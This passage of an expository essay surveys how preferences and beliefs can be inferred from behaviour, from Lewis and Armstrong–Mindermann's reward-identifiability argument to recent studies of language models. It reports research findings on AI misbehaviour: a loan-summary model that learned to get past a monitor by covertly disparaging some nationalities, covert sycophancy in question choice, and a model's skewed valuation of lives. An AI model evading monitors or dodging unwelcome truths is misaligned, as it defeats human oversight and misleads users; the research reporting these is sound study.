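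The philosopher David Lewis posed a broader problem in his paper "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis was not asking how anyone could find these things out in practice. He wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts determine them. His answer was a set of constraints, two of which connect Karl's attitudes to his life and behaviour:

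- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, which is roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place.
- **Rationalisation:** Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do.

The other constraints concern language. For example, Karl should usually be truthful, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behaviour and the evidence he has encountered, and then use them to interpret his words.

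Requiring an interpretation to rationalise the behaviour excludes very little, since every system has some intentional reading. The principle of charity therefore has to exclude most of the alternatives, but in the novice's case it supports a belief and a desire that together conflict with her move. The knight is in plain view, so she ought to believe that her queen is in danger. She has sat down to play chess, so she ought to want to win. If she has both the belief and the desire, her move was irrational. Most people would give up the belief and say that she overlooked the knight, because they know from experience, rather than from the principle of charity, that beginners often overlook threats.

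According to *Radical Interpretation PS*, which reprints Lewis's paper with his later additions, a mental state may fail to play its defining role in unusual cases, but such failures cannot be common. Lewis's view therefore allows a few people, but not most, to consistently act against their own desires.

### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) puts the problem in mathematical form. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner includes everything that affects how the system acts on its preferences, such as biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. The observer has to infer both *p* and *R* from π.

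"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation. Even this knowledge is not enough to identify the system's preferences. Any reward function can be paired with a planner (a model of how the system turns a reward function into behaviour) that ignores the reward and always produces the system's actual behaviour. Every such pair fits perfectly, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

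Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy but explain nothing. To build these pairs, they define *R*<sub>π</sub> as the reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the novice |
|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>π</sub>, which ignores the reward and always produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just moves that way |
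| *p*<sub>g</sub>, which is greedy and takes the highest immediate reward | *R*<sub>π</sub>: 1 for the move she makes, 0 for others | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and never errs |
| −*p*<sub>g</sub>, which is anti-greedy and takes the lowest immediate reward | −*R*<sub>π</sub>: −1 for the move she makes, 0 for others | She dislikes every move she makes, and always errs |

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and any other pair can be reversed in the same way. If −*p* is the planner that does with *R* what *p* does with −*R*, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If the novice wants to win and plays badly, her moves also fit someone who wants to lose and whose planner works against that goal.

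### Why more evidence of the same kind does not help

If we can assume that a system is rational, watching it in more situations helps us identify its preferences. For example, we can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that just likes turning right by moving the cheese. But if we know nothing about the system's rationality, each new situation only shows us more of its policy. That can't rule out the degenerate pairs, because they fit the whole policy by construction.

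In losing chess, a variant of chess, players win by getting rid of their pieces. Suppose the novice gives away her queen in ordinary chess but keeps it in losing chess. An observer who has seen her play both games still can't tell whether she wants to win them and is bad at it, or wants to lose them and is good at it.

When too many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that Occam's razor fails here too. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

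Suppose the shortest program for the novice's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100 bits. No pair that fits the policy can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to it would then make a shorter program for the policy. A degenerate pair is the policy with a few instructions added, such as "give 1 to the move this policy makes". If these take 200 bits, the pair is 1,000,200 bits long, and no pair that fits can be more than 300 bits shorter. The real figures depend on the programming language. The argument assumes a language that can express simple operations briefly, because someone could invent one in which the correct pair has a one-letter name.

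A degenerate pair can come close to the minimum and still not be the best explanation. If every extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a lead of 300 bits is overwhelming. So the argument also requires the pair we would consider correct to be longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main reason is that the correct pair has to sort behaviour into tastes and errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes this effect but doesn't identify it as a bias. People's judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and can change when someone hears a new argument, so a simple rule seems unlikely to capture them.

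A referee for NIPS 2018, the conference that accepted the paper, complained that the submitted version did not justify this assumption but found the authors' later explanation convincing.

The problem of reversed signs arises whether or not the conjecture is true. It takes almost no extra code to replace "pick the highest" with "pick the lowest" and change the sign of the reward, so simplicity gives us hardly any reason to think the novice wants to win rather than lose.

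Other definitions of simplicity don't help much. We could penalise explanations that take a long time to compute, but a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

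Choosing the wrong pair matters most if someone intends to act on it. Suppose a helper takes over the novice's next move and can either save her queen or give it up. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the best result the helper could have achieved and its actual result. If one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, the wrong choice has a regret of 2, the largest possible.

A helper that knows nothing about her reward could choose at random. If it saves the queen with probability *q*, its expected regret is 2(1 − *q*) if she wants to keep the queen and 2*q* if she wants to lose it. One of these is always at least 1, so no strategy has a better worst case than tossing a fair coin, which gives exactly 1 in both cases.

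The half-maximal regret theorem generalises this example. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the theorem in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards, and the same NIPS referee thought it the less original part of the paper. The theorem describes only the worst case, so a helper with good reason to think that most players want to win can expect to do much better, but that reason has to come from something other than the player's policy.

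### Would simplicity fail in physics too?

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that if this argument were sound, simplicity would also be useless for finding the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. Someone could instead say that the universe began empty and has a single law listing everything that ever happens, or they could put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both explanations are almost as short as the shortest one, for the same reason that the degenerate pairs are.

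Kokotajlo thought the conjecture was the weak point. The shortest program for a person's policy might be the person's real planner applied to their real reward. A degenerate pair would then contain that program plus extra instructions, so it would be longer, and simplicity would favour the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that the correct pair is very complicated, but this does not show that anything shorter would produce the same behaviour. Kokotajlo claimed only that their paper had not ruled out the correct pair being the shortest.

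Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, which corresponds to knowing a person's whole policy. Dividing that policy into a planner and a reward is a further step that no prediction can test. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened under different circumstances. If the only law is a list of events, then publishing the nuclear launch codes would have made no difference.

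In physics, however, experimenters can set up new conditions and watch the same laws act on them. Putting a different reward into the same planner is much harder. An observer could pay the novice £100 to lose and see how well she does it, but this assumes that the money outweighs whatever she wanted before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention that a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

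Armstrong also argued that the correct pair must be longer because it contains more information. A compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be longer than one that unpacks into only the first. Similarly, the correct pair produces both the person's behaviour and an account of which actions were mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that the behaviour and the mistakes might be related, since there could be a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour. Armstrong accepted this possibility, but thought it less likely because nobody has found such a method.

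Kokotajlo pointed out that any theory can be rewritten with two reversals that cancel out. For example, physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, and all their predictions would stay the same. This is a good objection to the claim that simplicity favours a degenerate pair. It is less convincing against the problem of reversed signs, because a helper who gets the sign of the novice's preferences wrong will give away her queen, whereas swapping the names of the charges would leave nobody worse off.

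### What other evidence can add

People mostly agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are claims about a person's planner or reward that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. One such assumption is that people who sit down to play chess usually want to win. The kinds of evidence people use in everyday life depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

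**Reports.** The novice may say, "I didn't see the knight." Her words are also behaviour, so a planner that ignores rewards could produce them. To learn about her from them, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and accurate about her own mind. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few such assumptions could let an observer learn much more. If a program learned from some labelled examples what counts as a bias, it might be able to use all of psychology as information about people, rather than just as a record of what psychologists write. But the paper also describes a pessimistic case, in which biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a bias, but it is formally very similar to paying more because the chocolate tastes better, which is not.

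In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to choose less patiently than they say they prefer to. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison requires fewer assumptions but still requires some, because someone may praise patience only to make a good impression.

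**Reactions.** The novice may groan when she sees the knight take her queen. This suggests that she wanted to keep it, assuming that people feel regret when they fail to get what they wanted. But an adult who is losing to a child on purpose may groan too. Letting the novice take the move back would be more informative. If she does, and then moves the queen to safety, she almost certainly wasn't trying to lose it, unless her planner works against her preferences. The observer can rule that out only by assuming that she is at least slightly rational.

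An observer can also point out the knight before she moves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a similar method for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot first watches a person who may be neglecting some features of the task, then directs the person's attention to those features and asks for new demonstrations. The calculation uses the same reward for both sets of demonstrations, but in the second set it assigns a high rationality parameter to the features the person was told to watch. So if the novice saves her queen once someone mentions the knight, the method would attribute her earlier move to inattention, because it assumes that the hint changed what she noticed and not what she wanted.

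A system's history can help an observer separate its preferences from its mistakes. If the novice learned the game an hour ago and nobody explained knights, she probably could not have foreseen the capture. This is a fact about her abilities and involves no judgment about what she ought to want. With a trained program, an observer may also know which outcomes earned rewards. But to conclude that the program now wants those outcomes, the observer has to assume that it did not learn to pursue something else that usually came with them. The CoinRun program earned its rewards by collecting coins, yet it ran past a nearby coin to the end of the level.

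Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can fold or match his bet by calling, and she calls. She may want to win money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

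The difference could show up in the procedure Alice follows. In one version, she estimates her probability of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. To use this evidence, the observer must correctly understand what each part of the procedure represents. If the number in the second version were Bob's probability of winning, Alice would be calling when she expected to win, so she would want the money in that version too. The parts of a brain have no labels, so an observer would first have to establish what each one represents.

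### What a known planner leaves open

Even if the observer has settled all this and knows exactly how the system turns rewards into actions, more than one reward may still fit its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of the problem by counting parameters. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. By their formula, the rewards, beliefs and patience behind the policy involve 321.

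They also give a reward that fits any noisy policy, namely the logarithm of each action's probability. If the novice takes the pawn 90% of the time and retreats the other 10%, rewards of ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.1 = −2.30 reproduce those probabilities exactly. This is the noisy equivalent of a greedy planner with a reward for whatever it does.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming either the beliefs or the reward. They often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which leaves only the reward to estimate. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about serving in each direction. The servers did not play optimally, which the researchers attributed to distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that little work has been done on distinguishing distorted beliefs from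 a failure to find the best action.

Even when a system's beliefs are correct, its behaviour can fit more than one set of preferences. Imagine two players, one of whom cares only about winning. The other also gets a point for each piece she captures and loses one for each piece she loses, but at the end of the game she gains or loses whatever points bring this balance back to zero. The extra points cancel out in every game, so the two will play alike, and nobody can tell from their moves whether they value captures for their own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this kind of ambiguity remains however much data the observer has.

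Whether this matters depends on how the observer will use the result. Skalse and Abate proved that if the noisy-choice model is correct, an observer can infer from the behaviour how the system ranks all its possible policies in the environment where it was watched. The observer learns less from a perfect optimiser, because its behaviour doesn't show which other policies it considers nearly as good. Getting the rationality parameter wrong doesn't change this ranking. But even a small error about how the environment works, or about how much the system discounts later rewards, can lead the observer to infer a reward almost unrelated to the real one. These results establish what an observer can guarantee, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

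The example of the mouse on the ice shows how a reward can fail in a new environment. The mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Suppose one mouse gets a reward of 1 for ending up on the right. Another gets a reward only for ending up on the left. It gets 3 if it chose right and slipped, and ⅓ if it chose left and didn't slip. The table gives the expected reward for each choice.

| Chance of moving as intended | Likes the right: chooses right / left | Likes the left: chooses right / left |
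|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.32 |

The two mice behave identically on the original ice, although they like opposite sides. When the ice becomes less slippery, the mouse that likes the left should start to choose left. Skalse and Abate proved that whenever the environment changes, however slightly, some pair of rewards will produce identical behaviour before the change and different behaviour after it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit when one player responds to another. Watching a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find a reward that would predict the responses to other policies.

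An observer who watched both mice on both kinds of ice could tell them apart. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved more generally that, when rewards depend only on the situation and the action, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. More environments therefore help an observer who knows the planner, but they don't remove the need to know it. The proof also assumes that the system understands each environment. If the mouse that likes the left has not noticed that the ice has changed, it will keep choosing right, and the observer will conclude that it likes the right.

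## Testing the attribution on new behaviour: language models

The last check on an attribution is whether it predicts behaviour that the observer did not use to make it. The check is stricter if the new behaviour is of a different kind. The commuter, for example, took the toll road on 73% of the days when it saved her 20 minutes. An observer who knows only this can expect her to take it about as often on such days next month. But the observer also inferred that she would pay £1 to save five minutes, and this should also hold when she isn't driving. If one train costs £3 more than another and saves 20 minutes, the same formula predicts that she will take the faster train 62% of the time. If she hardly ever takes it, perhaps she was paying the toll to avoid traffic lights, and the observer mistook this for a wish to save time.

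Researchers have recently run many such checks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike with a commuter, they can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next.

### Why language models are harder to interpret than animals

We can often work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that with animals we usually know the desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. A hungry dog that walks past a sandwich probably hasn't noticed it. Nobody knows in advance what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer has to infer its beliefs and desires together. Training selects for accurate predictions of text, but Smith and colleagues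 doubt that this tells us what a model wants, since natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes and we don't expect a dog to think about its genes.

Another difficulty is that a language model that only converses has no actions other than what it says. If someone tells us that the ice on a pond is safe but walks round it, we trust what they do more than what they say. If a model that only converses makes two contradictory statements, an observer has no other behaviour to show which one it believes. Models that write software or operate other programs also take actions that an observer can compare with their statements.

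A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the text it receives. It may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an experimenter who adds a sentence to change one belief may change the role too.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been trying to mislead the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex to write critically about the other nationalities. More summaries of the same kind wouldn't show which, but an observer could tell the model that nobody is monitoring it and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

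### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to different questions fit a single belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** The model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **A game:** The model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was.
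- **Social science:** The model read a description of a survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

The model answered 16 questions about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale or by choosing between ranges. In one, it made an ordinary decision, such as whether to test the patient. In the other 12, it made a decision under one of three kinds of instruction, each at four levels. For example, it might be told to act if the probability of disease was above 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to accept a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one otherwise. These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. If the probability of disease is *z*, the bet is worth 4*z* − (1 − *z*) = 5*z*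 − 1 points, which is positive when *z* is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. In a simplified version of their formula for the last 12 questions,

odds of acting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of the threshold)^β,

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and β again measures how sharply choices favour the better option. Suppose *z* is 25% and β is 4. The odds of *z* are 1/3 and the odds of a 20% threshold are 1/4, so the odds of acting are (4/3)⁴ = 3.2, a probability of 76%. The model should act only 16% of the time if the threshold is a third, and 99% of the time if it is 10%.

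Without restrictions, a single number could encode any set of answers, just as a name could stand for any frame of dots. The formula prevents this by requiring that a stronger belief always make the action more likely. Smolin and Wilder also tried two numbers for each case, and then a more flexible curve, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the predictions rank answers in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in answers (R²). Weaker models were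 much less predictable.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two kinds of instruction and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed the instruction and the domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. An observer could therefore predict a model's bets about werewolves from what it did with medical thresholds.

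A model may say that an event is 60% likely but refuse a bet on it at good odds. This looks inconsistent, though a person who dislikes risk might also refuse the bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, while the strongest model showed little of this effect. But the weaker models' answers still rose and fell together from case to case. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have a degree of belief but don't convert it into numbers and decisions in the same way each time.

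Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers. Observers can therefore often learn what such a model believes by asking it.

The experiment covers only questions with two possible answers and one-step decisions. It also tests beliefs more than preferences, because most of the instructions specified how the model should weigh its mistakes. A model with no preferences of its own could score well by following those instructions.

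### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had specified. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders and combined the results, because models sometimes choose an option because of its position.

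They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices between them, two of which are circular. A model that chose at random would therefore make circular choices in a quarter of triples. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

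Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. They valued some situations according to what they were likely to lead to, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Answering these questions goes beyond choosing between A and B, but the situations are still hypothetical.

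Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about 10 American lives to save one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The estimate comes from curves of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, which give the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. These curves rise slowly, so a modest gap between them implies a large exchange rate. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 implies a rate of 10 to 1, and half that gap implies about 3 to 1. So the direction of the preference may be more reliable than its size.

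### What models say and what they choose

People's stated preferences can differ from their revealed preferences because people often report what they think they ought to want. Language models' stated preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of questioning.

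*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in detailed scenarios, and found that the two often differed. For example, a model might be asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then asked to decide what to do at the controls of a runaway trolley. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the second answer is also a stated preference, because the model has no reason to think it controls a trolley.

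Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison between tedious and creative tasks held output length constant, so avoiding long answers can't alone explain the difference. More capable models showed a larger difference.

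In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by not answering the question.

The researchers also let the models choose what to write about. A separate language model described 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative. The researchers then wrote questions that called for contemplative answers, and nearly all the models preferred these to questions people had asked on Quora. The models' free writing therefore predicted their later choices. But a language model had helped write the new questions, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so style may explain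 part of the result.

As in the earlier study, more capable models chose more consistently. But some models strongly favoured either the first or the second option, regardless of what it was. When Wang and colleagues excluded these models, the trend weakened somewhat for the Quora questions, and for tasks from various occupations it could easily have been due to chance.

The method is adapted from experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. It assumes that having to do a task matters to a language model, as being paid matters to a person. Even if having to do a task doesn't matter to the model, its choices still show which tasks it tends to take on.

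### Preferences in medical decisions

Most real choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how strongly the model seemed to prefer avoiding each kind of mistake, using the same kind of noisy-choice rule as inverse reinforcement learning.

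Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, which makes it the best choice.

The researchers also asked the models what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the best choice under the reported costs and under the fitted ones. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

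| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models described their own preferences poorly. The fitted costs had an advantage because they came from the models' decisions. A better test of the fitted costs is whether they predict what the models do when something changes.

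Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much their decisions would improve if they adopted those costs and kept the same beliefs. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The predictions seem to have missed mainly because the models only partly adopted the new costs. When the researchers based the predictions on costs fitted to the new decisions instead of the costs in the instructions, the correlation rose to 0.91.

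They also gave the models the true probabilities and predicted the improvement, assuming that only the models' beliefs would change. The prediction failed, with a correlation of −0.26. The models had also become less willing to defer, as though their aversion to deferring had grown. Even including a model's own earlier estimate in the prompt changed its apparent preferences. The same preferences therefore don't describe a model's decisions both with and without an explicit probability, and an observer who changes a model's beliefs through the prompt can't assume that its preferences will stay the same.

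### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If a model really wants an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

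Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing which outcome had been offered. The experiment also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice. The table gives the results, excluding ties.

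| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for extra effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work, although the models could improve it when prompted to. They did worse work when the prize would fund a harmful cause, so what it funded had some effect. A preference that predicts 94% of choices between A and B may therefore predict nothing about effort.

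Another possible explanation is that the models prefer the outcomes but doubt that the sponsor exists, or don't connect better writing with a better chance of winning. A person who cared deeply about a charity wouldn't write a better essay for a prize they thought was imaginary. The result counts strongly against the preference only if the models believe that their work affects the outcome.

Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who will receive the money. Persistence and quality are different measures of effort, so a preference might affect one and not the other.

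### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares preferences from 15 choice tests (ten established and five new) with behaviour in three games. In one game, two players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In another, both risk a loss if they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. In every game, a model can have preferences about its own earnings, the other player's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment.

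Suppose each token a player contributes to the fund returns 0.4 to that player and gives 0.8 to the other, so contributing a token lowers that player's own earnings by 0.6. If a model puts weight *s* on the other player's earnings and 1 − *s* on its own, a single contribution is worthwhile when 0.8*s* is greater than 0.6(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above 0.43. An observer who sees the model contribute might conclude that it is fairly generous.

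But suppose the other player always copies the model's last move. Each token the model contributes then lowers its payoff by 0.6 in the current round and raises it by 0.8 in the next. A selfish model will contribute in every round except the last if it plans ahead, and never if it considers only the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with several possible weaknesses in decision-making, such as ignoring later rounds and repeating the last move. They also told the model what rule the other player would follow, so the observer would not have to guess what the model believed about it.

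The preferences estimated from the choice tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but estimates from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. Besides sharing outcomes, all three games involve another player and may last several rounds, whereas the tests were single decisions. The successful predictions across games are therefore good evidence that the estimates describe how models behave in such games, but weaker evidence that the models have preferences that apply everywhere.

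### Comparing behaviour with an internal map

A model that pursues a goal may still fail because it lacks the ability or has a false belief. Tom Everitt and colleagues took ability into account in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* summarises their results as showing that language models' goal-directedness differs from their performance and carries over from one task to another.

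The second study looked for false beliefs in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model was shown an entire grid, including its walls, as text and had to reach a goal square. The researchers trained a small network to read what the model represented at each square from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares. They placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, but recorded the walls poorly.

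The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average across the grid sizes, 58% of the model's wrong moves were among the best moves on its map. If the map shows what the model believes, many of its failures come from false beliefs and are weaker evidence that it lacks the goal.

Some of these moves would have matched by chance, because there are only four directions. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did, at about 87% against 82.5%. Changing the model's internal activity in one layer at a time did not change its moves. The maps show what information the model contains, but these experiments don't establish that it uses that information to choose its moves.

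The study also found behaviour that an observer would not have predicted by attributing only the stated goal of reaching the target square. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key on 17% of journeys, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The study suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Who holds the preference?

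Suppose a language model shows a strong preference for protecting the environment in one conversation but not in another. The preference might belong to the trained model, whose settings are the same in every conversation. It might instead belong to the one conversation, or to a persona, a character that the model can play in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder trace these options to work by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), David Chalmers (2025), and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026).

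Goldstein and Lederman discuss interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are well predicted by attributing them. Whether or not predictive success is enough for a mind, an observer can use it to compare the options, by attributing the preference to each in turn and seeing which attribution best predicts the behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder did this for beliefs. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then continued from each piece of reasoning several times to get a probability. Suppose one piece of reasoning about a Werewolf player leads to answers of 20% to 25%, and another to answers of 40% to 45%. The two conversations then seem to have different beliefs, although the same model produced both. In the experiment, differences between pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case.

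Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so the conversations also had something in common. But the predictions were usually better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

The preferences inferred from a model's behaviour can also depend on its persona. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 descriptions of what to value, such as the model's own earnings or the environment, and the preferences they inferred from the games broadly followed these descriptions. An observer who had studied a model only in an environmentalist role would predict its behaviour poorly in a selfish one. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions.

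Different models share some preferences. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked kinds of question in similar ways, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, probably because they learned from much of the same text. But neither result shows whether the preferences belong to the model or to the persona it plays, because developers train most of these models to play a similar helpful assistant. An observer could test this by giving several models the same range of personas and checking whether the model or the persona better predicts the choices.

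The choice also depends on what the observer wants to predict. An observer who wants to predict a model's next answer in a conversation should study that conversation. A hospital considering the model for kidney screening should test it in many separate conversations, because the model will reason from scratch about each patient.

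## What a successful attribution shows about the system

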